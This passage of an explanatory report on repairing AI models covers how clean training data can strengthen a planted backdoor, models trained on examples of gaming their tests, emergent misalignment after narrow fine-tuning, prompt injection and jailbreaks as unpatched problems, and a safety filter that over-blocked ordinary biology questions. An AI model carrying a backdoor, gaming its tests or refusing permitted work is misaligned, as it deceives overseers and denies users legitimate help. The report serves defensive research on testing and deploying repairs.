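where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With unrelated clean examples, q is 0 and the share stays at 3%.

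The researchers chose those constants to illustrate the idea, so the rough agreement with the measured 72% isn't strong evidence for the formula. The formula's prediction about unrelated data did hold in this experiment, where the model produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean lists. But the clean data doesn't always have to match closely. In an experiment with examples of a model gaming its tests, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with closely matching clean data, and to 9.7% with one set of general instructions.

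The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the classifier classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%.

It would be safer for a repair team to test a suspect batch of data together with the data it will accompany. A team that trains a small model on the batch alone might see nothing wrong and put the batch back. Diluting the batch is no substitute for removing it, since Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from only about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

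Removing the trigger may also help. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, the German disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. They suggest removing marks that reveal where data came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several sources, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

These experiments don't show that further training to remove an existing backdoor makes it worse. Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single round of training, whereas a repair would usually add clean data afterwards. Apart from the image classifier, they tested only two small language models, using poisoned data they built themselves. They didn't study initial training or the full fine-tuning of larger models.

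### Which vulnerabilities can a developer fully patch?

Leaked training data and backdoors are the clearest exceptions to the claim that nobody can fully patch a trained model, because both can have an identifiable cause in the data. If the developer finds every copy of a leaked phone number and trains a new model without them, that model can't have memorised the number. Retraining also removes a backdoor if the developer finds and excludes all the poisoned data. Finding all the relevant data is hard, and retraining may be unreasonably expensive. Unlearning and further training are cheaper but offer much less certainty.

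Correcting the training data is not a remedy for misclassified images, because a classifier trained entirely on correct data can still be sensitive to noise. Lohn and Hoffman wrote in 2022 that there were no complete fixes for this. Part of the reason is that adversarial training requires the developer to decide in advance which image changes to defend against, and the developer can't search all of those changes. Lohn and Hoffman's evidence is old and supports their claim better for subtle noise than for every way of fooling a vision model.

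Training can make a known jailbreak technique fail most of the time, and sometimes nearly always. But no developer has shown that its model resists every technique, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers eventually jailbroke every system they tried. This is evidence that complete protection doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't show that such protection is impossible. Attacks have become more expensive, as FAR.AI's estimate of over $14,000 for two leading models suggests.

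The claim is strongest for prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that month. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts call the risk "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it can read text and act on it, and an attacker exploits the same ability. Training has made current models much better at telling whose instructions to follow, but it hasn't given them a strict boundary between instructions and data, which a different design might provide.

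Until then, developers have to assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI compares this to running a customer service desk. A company trains its staff to recognise dishonest customers, but it also limits the refunds they can give, because it expects someone to fool them eventually.

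## Testing that the repair has broken nothing else

A candidate model that resists the reported attack may do something else worse than it did before the repair, which programmers call a regression. A ten-line patch to a program can also cause a regression, but usually only in code that depends on those ten lines. A language model uses the same weights to refuse dangerous requests, translate letters and solve equations, so a repair to one behaviour can change any of the others.

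### Why unrelated answers change

Fine-tuning moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss on the training examples. Suppose example A is a jailbreak prompt paired with a refusal, and B is an unrelated question about tax. After one small training step on A,

change in loss on B ≈ −learning rate × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

The part in brackets is the total you get by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the total is positive, the step also improves the answer to B, and if it is negative, the answer gets worse. In a toy model with two weights, gradients of (2, −1) for A and (1, 3) for B give 2 − 3 = −1, so repairing A makes B slightly worse. A developer can calculate this for one question, but not for every question that users might ask.

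Whether a slightly higher loss produces a wrong answer depends on the margin by which the model scored the right answer above the alternatives. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that when margins are small, a slight shift can overturn an answer the model used to get right. Mixing ordinary prompts into the fine-tuning data helps, but it mainly protects answers to questions that resemble those prompts.

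### Counting what an update breaks

A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of items in the test.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

The old model got 900 of 1,000 questions right. The new one loses 40 of those and gains 50 others, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. The negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. Some researchers divide by the 900 questions the old model got right, which gives 4.4%, so it helps to check which rate a paper uses. Accuracy shows only the net gain of ten, but the update would break a company's product if it depends on some of the 40 lost answers.

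McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether the overall change could be due to chance. It ignores the items on which the models agree and compares the number lost, b, with the number gained, c:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 50)² / (40 + 50) ≈ 1.1

If the two models were equally accurate, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A result of 1.1 is therefore weak evidence that the new model is better. With 90 flips, reaching the threshold would take about 55 gains and 35 losses.

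Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted the test to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has damaged it. A common mistake is to treat the two models' scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions. In a typical case, this would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 and hide real losses. Their version of the test could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3%. They also recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to flip between the two models, because running them costs money and reveals nothing about the difference.

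But the test measures only the balance of gains and losses. An update that lost 50 correct answers and gained 50 would score zero, the best possible result. Someone therefore also has to check which answers were lost, because 40 wrong answers about medicine doses are more worrying than 40 scattered mistakes.

Some of the 40 may not be real losses. A model's answers vary at random, and as Kübler and colleagues point out, they can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, because of rounding errors that depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small open-weight models 2,000 questions ten times each and found that single runs missed 42% of the questions on which performance had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those on which it hadn't. A developer should therefore rerun both the apparent flips and a sample of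 the items that seemed unchanged before trying to fix anything.

Published margins of error are often too narrow as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical test procedures understate them by 40 to 60%. Its method treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit because they aren't independent.

### How many answers break in practice

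Even retraining a model on the same data changes many of its answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If switching from one copy to the other fixed as many answers as it broke, it would break 5.2% of answers without improving accuracy. A developer that retrains from scratch to remove poisoned data should expect similar changes in answers unrelated to the poison.

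Yan and colleagues reduced the problem with focal distillation, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty is larger for images that the old model got right. In one test this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those images extra weight in training, without copying the old model's outputs, helped much less and made results worse on a second dataset.

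A security team would have to adapt the method, because the old model's behaviour includes the vulnerability. The team could apply the penalty to ordinary examples but not to attacks.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, mostly at Apple, extended this work to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They studied what happens when a company has adapted a model to its own task and the underlying model changes. In one case, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong.

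Their remedy trains a small set of extra weights on the company's task. When the model being trained predicts the next token correctly, it learns to match the new model, and when it is wrong, it learns to match the old one. This cut negative flips by about 40%, to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, so part of the reduction came from making fewer mistakes overall. The results were much weaker for some other updates, and in one case negative flips rose slightly. (The researchers also counted cases in which both models were wrong in different ways, because people learn to work around familiar mistakes.)

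Current commercial models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the models' labels to check for false alarms, they found almost none.

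| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

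The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored differences in surface format. A person reading the answers might never notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

These shares are probably higher than a developer would see after a security repair, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, and they compared whole new model versions. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, but the comparison can't show whether that training caused any of the losses. It does show that average scores aren't enough to support a developer's assurance that a model's normal abilities are unaffected.

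In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which answers an update would break, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best everywhere. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while the comparison with the old model was more often useful for code and harder maths.

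In tests, sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain (1.8 points) in only one of the three highlighted cases, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. This policy would be dangerous after a security repair, since an attacker could try to write requests that reach the unrepaired model.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

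An early dispute about ChatGPT shows how easily one kind of change in a model can be mistaken for another in testing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. On one task, saying whether a number is prime, GPT-4 did far worse in June, and many readers concluded that the model had deteriorated.

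Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that these readers had misinterpreted the study by confusing behaviour with capability. A model may have an ability and not use it in response to a particular prompt, and fine-tuning can change the response without removing the ability. They also found that all 500 numbers in the first version of the test were prime. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't, both models appeared to be guessing without checking, with the March model nearly always answering "prime" and the June model "not prime".

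Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. This may not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, because the two tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew from all non-primes, many of which are obviously divisible by 2 or 5. The March model could have spotted those and guessed at the rest.

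The June model had also stopped working step by step when asked to, which probably explains much of the drop. A different prompt or more fine-tuning might reverse this change in behaviour, but it still breaks customers' products that relied on the old behaviour. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period, and Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

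The study's coding test had a similar problem. It counted the newer GPT-4's programs as failures if the model had added text around the code, even if the code was correct. A developer that wants to know what an update has broken should therefore score content and format separately, and make sure a model can't pass or fail a test by always giving the same answer.

### Losing earlier safety training

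An update can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could make models less safe, though to a lesser extent than fine-tuning on harmful ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations. Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in its much longer initial training.

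*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that take spoken input, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate from under 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers chose those recordings for their similarity to other material, so a random set would probably do less harm.

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can have even broader effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies models that behave badly across many topics after fine-tuning on one. In an example from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A repair team wouldn't normally use such data on purpose, but it could include badly labelled examples by accident.

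A developer can check for these losses by keeping a library of old attacks and trying all of them on each candidate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for a security regression, in which an attack that failed on the old model succeeds on the new one. A lower average attack success rate can hide some of these flips, just as higher average accuracy can hide new errors.

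### Counting blocked harmless requests

Repairs that make a model or filter more cautious also tend to block more harmless requests. Even a very small increase matters on a large service. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a new filter that blocks an extra 0.1% of them blocks 10,000 more each day.

Small changes in refusal rates are hard to measure with a small sample. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 real conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's web summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the increase as not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but an increase of that size would affect 38,000 of 10 million conversations. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), acknowledges that the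 refusals and the extra computation limited the system's practical use.

A filter that blocks none of 3,000 harmless test requests could still block almost 10,000 harmless requests a day on the service above. Showing that it blocks fewer than 0.01% of harmless requests would take about 30,000 test requests without a single block.

The choice of test requests matters as much as their number. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks. The undefended model refused 12% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, and the defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer that tested only ordinary tasks would have missed most of the added refusals.

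Correcting an overcautious filter can take much longer than switching it on. At its release, Claude Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a new version of the filter that cut these diversions by about 85%. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The update came out about two months after the model. Anthropic says it chose to block too much at first rather than delay the model by weeks or months.

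A filter at least limits the possible kinds of regression, because it can withhold correct answers but can't alter the answers it lets through. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. Its method leaves the answers unchanged, adds only the option of declining, and sets the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers would be lost.

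### A release test in order

A developer can run the quick tests first, so that a bad candidate repair fails before anyone spends days testing it. The times below are rough estimates for a large developer with automated tests, because developers rarely publish how long their tests take.

| Step | What the developer does | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attack | Repeats it several hundred times on the old and new models under the original conditions | Minutes to run, hours for people to check |
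| Variants | Tries reworded versions and different requests, and asks human testers to beat the repair | Hours for automated tests, days for people |
| Old attacks | Reruns the attacks that earlier repairs stopped | Hours |
| Ordinary tasks | Gives both models the same questions, including harmless ones that look risky, and examines the negative flips | Hours to two days |
| Live traffic | Sends about 1% of requests to the new model, then gradually more | A day to a week |
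| Rollback | Sets limits before the live test, and restores the earlier version if the new one exceeds them | Minutes to decide, up to a day to carry out |

Computing power need not cause the main delay. Xu and Wu took about two weeks to collect 135,000 answers, but they ran only 36 requests at a time. A developer that ran 3,600 at a time could finish in under four hours. Human review takes longer, especially if reviewers have to judge whether an unusual answer is dangerous or just odd.

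The share of live traffic sent to the new model has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the service handles 10 million requests a day and normally refuses 0.5% of them. If 1% of traffic goes to the new model, the developer can compare 100,000 requests a day with an equal number sent to the old one. If the new model refused 0.6%, there would be about 600 refusals against 500. Chance typically produces a difference of about 33, so the increase would be fairly clear after one day. With only 0.1% of traffic, the daily counts would be about 60 and 50, and equally clear evidence would take about ten days.

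Some flaws also take time to notice. OpenAI needed several days of live use to recognise that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic. Useful rollback conditions therefore cover complaints and unusual behaviour as well as measured rates. For example, a developer might roll back a patch if any old attack works again, if refusals of harmless requests rise by more than 0.1 percentage points, or if reviewers confirm a serious new kind of error.

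Staged release delays the update for most users, which matters more for security repairs than for other updates. While 1% of users have the repaired model, the other 99% still have the vulnerable one, and an attacker can open new accounts until one reaches it. Rolling back the repair exposes everyone again. The developer can reduce both risks by leaving a temporary filter on for all users until the new model has passed. If people are already exploiting the vulnerability, it may be reasonable to release the repair after the first few steps and run the remaining tests afterwards.

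### Regressions in conventional software

Software patches cause regressions too, and AI-written patches can do so often. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. The researchers excluded attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch, which left 6,080 patches to grade.

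Only 26.0% of the patches fixed the vulnerability without breaking anything. Another 20.1% fixed it but also changed the program's behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. Correct guidance about the cause and the fix raised the share of clean patches only to 31%, and incorrect guidance lowered it to 15%.

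Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose vulnerabilities with complex official fixes for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, so these figures don't apply to software patches in general. The grades are averages of assessments by the same two models, with people reviewing disagreements. 1Password also acknowledges feedback that its test conditions may have held the models back, and both models' developers have since released stronger ones.

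Many of the patches were too narrow, as fine-tuning often is. They blocked the example attack and passed the available tests, but a different input could still exploit the underlying weakness. A programmer can at least read a software patch and see that it doesn't fix the real problem, which nobody can do with changed weights.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a well-known software regression with an update to Falcon, which watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. About 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand.

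The update contained new data for detecting attacks, not a patch for a vulnerability. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the data required 21 inputs and the program supplied only 20. An automated check should have caught the mismatch but had its own bug. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, but sent this kind of data to every customer at once.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to CrowdStrike's detection data is a filter update. It is also small, frequent and urgent, which makes it tempting to release without the full set of tests. A faulty filter on the developer's own servers would be much easier to withdraw, since nobody would have to visit users' computers. After the crash, CrowdStrike began to release its detection data in stages as well.

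## Delivering the repair to hosted models and downloaded copies

A repaired model protects users only after it replaces the vulnerable one, and how long that takes depends mainly on who holds the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, except customers who have chosen to stay on an older version. Each person who has downloaded the weights decides whether and when to switch.

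### Hosted models and pinned versions

People who use a chat app get whatever model the developer puts behind it. Companies that build products on a hosted model specify a model by name in each request they send through a programming interface (API). Some names are general, such as "gemini-flash-latest", and the developer can point them at a new model at any time. Others refer to one dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Choosing a dated version, or pinning, protects a company from sudden regressions because it can test the next version before switching, but its product keeps the old version's vulnerabilities until it switches.

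A pinned version lasts until the developer retires it. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promise customers a minimum notice period. Google's recent notices, which appear in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, have given customers less time.

| Developer | Notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
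| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| Google | Two to four weeks in several recent cases | Gemini 4 Argon: 1 to 15 December 2026 |

The notice period starts only when the developer announces a retirement, so a vulnerable version can remain available for much longer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, more than three years after its release. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Claude Fable 5 before June 2027.

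The notice that providers actually give also varies. Anthropic gave about six months for some models in 2025 but has given about 60 days each time since February 2026. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API three months later, and its list includes no reason for giving less than six months' notice. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so API customers who had pinned the model could keep it 11 months longer than most ChatGPT users.

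Customers who request a specific version of a hosted model may not get it. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Redirecting requests gets a new model to customers quickly, but a company that hasn't tested the new model may discover the regressions in its own product. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it warned that API changes could stop existing programs from working.

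None of these developers presents the retirements as security repairs. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Developers can act faster in an emergency. OpenAI's notice periods have an exception for safety concerns, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. A developer can also put a new filter in front of an old version, since both run on its servers. Pinned customers may wait months for a repair, but they can get a mitigation much sooner.

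Customers who have fine-tuned a hosted model have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model and test the result, because their version comes from the old weights. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the models they came from. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning service, so some will have to find another way to adapt the replacement.

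### Downloaded weights

Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A developer can remove a model from its own page, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that others may have stored or reposted it. Repaired weights help only those who install them, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees they will. A developer can also release a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that anyone running the model can easily switch the filter off.

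Some evidence of how people maintain their copies comes from Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded language models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 and found publicly reachable Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses. Two well-known models, listed as "llama3:latest" and "mistral:latest", appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. The models therefore stayed in use somewhere, but the median address was visible for only five days, so the scans don't show that any one owner kept an old copy.

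The researchers also checked whether owners updated Ollama itself after the release of fixes for five vulnerabilities. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version had upgraded. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still vulnerable. The share of vulnerable servers fell for most of the five, sometimes steeply, but mainly because new servers with newer versions replaced old ones. Some people also set up new servers with old software. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a vulnerability that let attackers run their own code.

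These figures cover the program, not the weights, and owners who leave a server open to the whole internet are probably less careful than most. An owner who upgraded and changed address would also count as having disappeared. But updating Ollama is much simpler than replacing a model, which may change the answers an owner relies on. Owners who don't update Ollama therefore seem unlikely to replace a model promptly.

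People eventually move to newer models for other reasons. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through the research papers that used them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, compared with 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Papers lag behind the work they describe, and businesses may behave differently from scientists. Even so, a developer that relied on people losing interest in a vulnerable model could wait years, and use might still be growing when the wait began.

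### Fine-tuned and compressed descendants

Many downloaded models become the basis for new ones. Someone may fine-tune a model for medical questions, merge its weights with another model's, or compress it to run on a laptop. The new model is likely to inherit the original's flaws, because fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly and compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Further training can sometimes weaken a flaw or add others.

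Repairing a model doesn't repair the models already fine-tuned from it. Suppose the original weights are W, fine-tuning added a change D, and the developer's repair adds a change R. The fine-tuned model's weights are still W + D. Its owner can redo the fine-tuning on the repaired model, W + R, or try adding R directly to get W + D + R. Adding R directly is quicker, but D and R were each computed for the original model and may interfere with each other, so the owner would need to test the combination.

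Nguyen, Le and Babar's *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Public code on GitHub still referred to 3,757 of them. People had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 descendants, and the database had flagged 43 of those too. One flagged model, a small text classifier, had 24 descendants, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

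Most of the dangers in this study came from files that could run hidden code when someone opened them, not from jailbreaks or other behaviour in the weights. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the flagged model with the most mentions existed only for software tests. The results are better evidence of how people respond to warnings than of how often bad behaviour passes to descendant models.

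The number of descendants is probably an undercount, because Nguyen and colleagues relied on owners to declare which model they had started from. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. A developer announcing a repair often can't tell who needs it. *modelDNA* proposes identifying a model's relatives by comparing samples of their weights, which could find some of the missing descendants.

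Others are trying to make the repair easier to install. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a safety patch that an organisation can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it, even if the supplier hasn't revealed exactly how it made the model. This could save the organisation a lot of work, but it would still have to learn about the patch and choose to use it.

### Cylance: one model, two delivery times

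In 2019, a repair to the antivirus product CylancePROTECT reached hosted and installed copies at different speeds. The product used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. On 18 July, the security company Skylight Cyber announced that simple changes to malicious files could make the product accept them. Skylight Cyber reported a success rate of about 85%, while Cylance's own tests found 50%.

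On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) reported that it had fixed the version that scored files on its own servers, and that a new version of the software would reach customers' computers "in the next few days". The company therefore fixed the hosted model three days after the attack became public, but it didn't say when the last installed copy received the fix.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published on 1 August, adds that installed copies should have updated automatically if they had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July. Most customers therefore did not have to decide whether to install the repair, whereas owners of downloaded weights do. But a computer without an internet connection would have stayed vulnerable, and some customers may not have known they had the product. The medical equipment company BD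 warned in its *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability* that workstations in some of its products ran CylancePROTECT, and that its list of them was incomplete.

A repair that is delivered quickly can also be incomplete. Cylance added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the file features that attackers could most easily manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published attack, but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar ones. It advised customers to use other defences as well as the patch.

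### Measuring exposure

Delivery time alone is a poor way to compare these cases, because a filter may stop most attacks long before a repair arrives, while a repair may stop only some of them. A simple measure of exposure combines time, reach and effectiveness:

exposure = sum over all periods of (days × share of users unprotected × attack success rate)

One unit is one day on which an attack always works and no user is protected. The table applies the formula to three invented cases over the 90 days after a report.

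| Invented case | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: a filter arrives after 3 days and new weights after 60 | (3 × 100% × 80%) + (57 × 100% × 5%) + (30 × 100% × 1%) | 5.55 |
| Installed software: a complete fix arrives after 30 days, and 60% of users are unpatched on average afterwards | (30 × 100% × 100%) + (60 × 60% × 100%) | 66 |
| Downloaded model: nobody updates it | 90 × 100% × 80% | 72 |

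In the hosted case, everyone counts as unprotected throughout because the filter and the new weights still let some attacks through. The 60% figure for software is plausible. If the unpatched share halved every 43 days, in line with Verizon's median, it would average about 64% over the 60 days after the fix.

The hosted model comes out far ahead, but the ranking depends on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

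| Changed assumption | Hosted model | Software | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55 | 66 | 72 |
| 20% of the hosted model's users pin the old version and get no filter | 18.8 | 66 | 72 |
| The filter doesn't work, so only the new weights help | 48.3 | 66 | 72 |
| The software runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor fixes it after 3 days | 5.55 | 3 | 72 |
| A quarter of the downloaded model's users install the repaired weights after 60 days | 5.55 | 66 | 66.1 |
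| Each attacker makes 100 independent attempts | 78.7 | 66 | 90 |

Pinning or a useless filter makes the hosted model look much worse, but it still does better than installed software. If the software runs on the vendor's servers instead, it moves ahead of the hosted model. Much of the hosted model's advantage in the original example therefore comes from hosting rather than from being a trained model. Hosting helps most in cases like OpenAI's one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent.

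Repeated attempts can also reverse the ranking. Over 100 attempts, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 1% chance becomes 63%. An attacker can't get past a complete software patch by trying again, so the figure for software stays at 66. With these invented numbers, the hosted model does worse than the software at about 47 attempts, unless the developer blocks the attacker first.

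The difference between installed software and the downloaded model is too small to mean much. It would disappear if the attack worked 73% of the time instead of 80%, or if about a quarter of users updated. Over a longer period the gap would probably widen. After a year without updates, the downloaded model's exposure would reach 292, while the hosted model's would be 8.3 if the attack's success rate against it stayed at 1%. The software's exposure would depend on how many people eventually installed the patch.

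An average over users makes most sense for attacks whose victims are users, such as prompt injection. Each person who moves to a repaired model becomes harder to attack, whatever other people do. With a jailbreak, the attacker is a user and can choose which copy to use. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one sufficiently capable vulnerable copy, so repairing 99% of copies may achieve little if the attacker already has an unrepaired one.

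## Over-the-air repairs to vehicles and medical devices

Cars and medical devices fall somewhere between hosted models and downloaded weights. Each runs its own copy of a model, but the manufacturer can often replace that copy with an over-the-air update, which sends new software or weights over a network without a workshop visit. A driving system has to keep working when it loses its connection, so it can't depend on a filter on the developer's servers as a chatbot can. A hasty repair is also riskier because the system's mistakes can kill people.

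Recalls are the examples with the best-documented dates. In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, and offer a free remedy. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is a download. The recalls by Tesla and by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, involved no attacker, so they concern flaws rather than vulnerabilities. A security repair would go through the same process.

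### From a failure to an updated fleet

A driving system usually has learned components that recognise objects and predict what other road users will do, and a planner that chooses the car's path. The planner may also be learned, or it may follow rules that engineers wrote. A repair typically goes through five steps.

1. Engineers collect the sensor recordings of the failure and search the fleet's other recordings for similar cases, because one example is rarely enough to train on.
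2. They retrain a component on these cases or add a rule, such as "stay still while a school bus has its stop arm out". A rule is quicker to write and easier to check, but it works only if the car has recognised the bus and the arm.
3. They run the new software on recorded drives and in simulation.
4. They release it to part of the fleet and watch for new problems.
5. They release it to the remaining vehicles.

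Replaying a recorded drive no longer shows what would have happened once the new software brakes where the old software kept going, because the other drivers in the recording can't react. A simulator can make them react, but the result is only as good as its model of how people drive.

Most of the time in an over-the-air repair goes into finding the cause, making the change and gathering evidence that it works. Sending the file is much quicker. A 10-gigabyte update takes about 27 minutes over a 50-megabit-per-second connection. Installation may have to wait until the car is parked, but that adds hours, not weeks.

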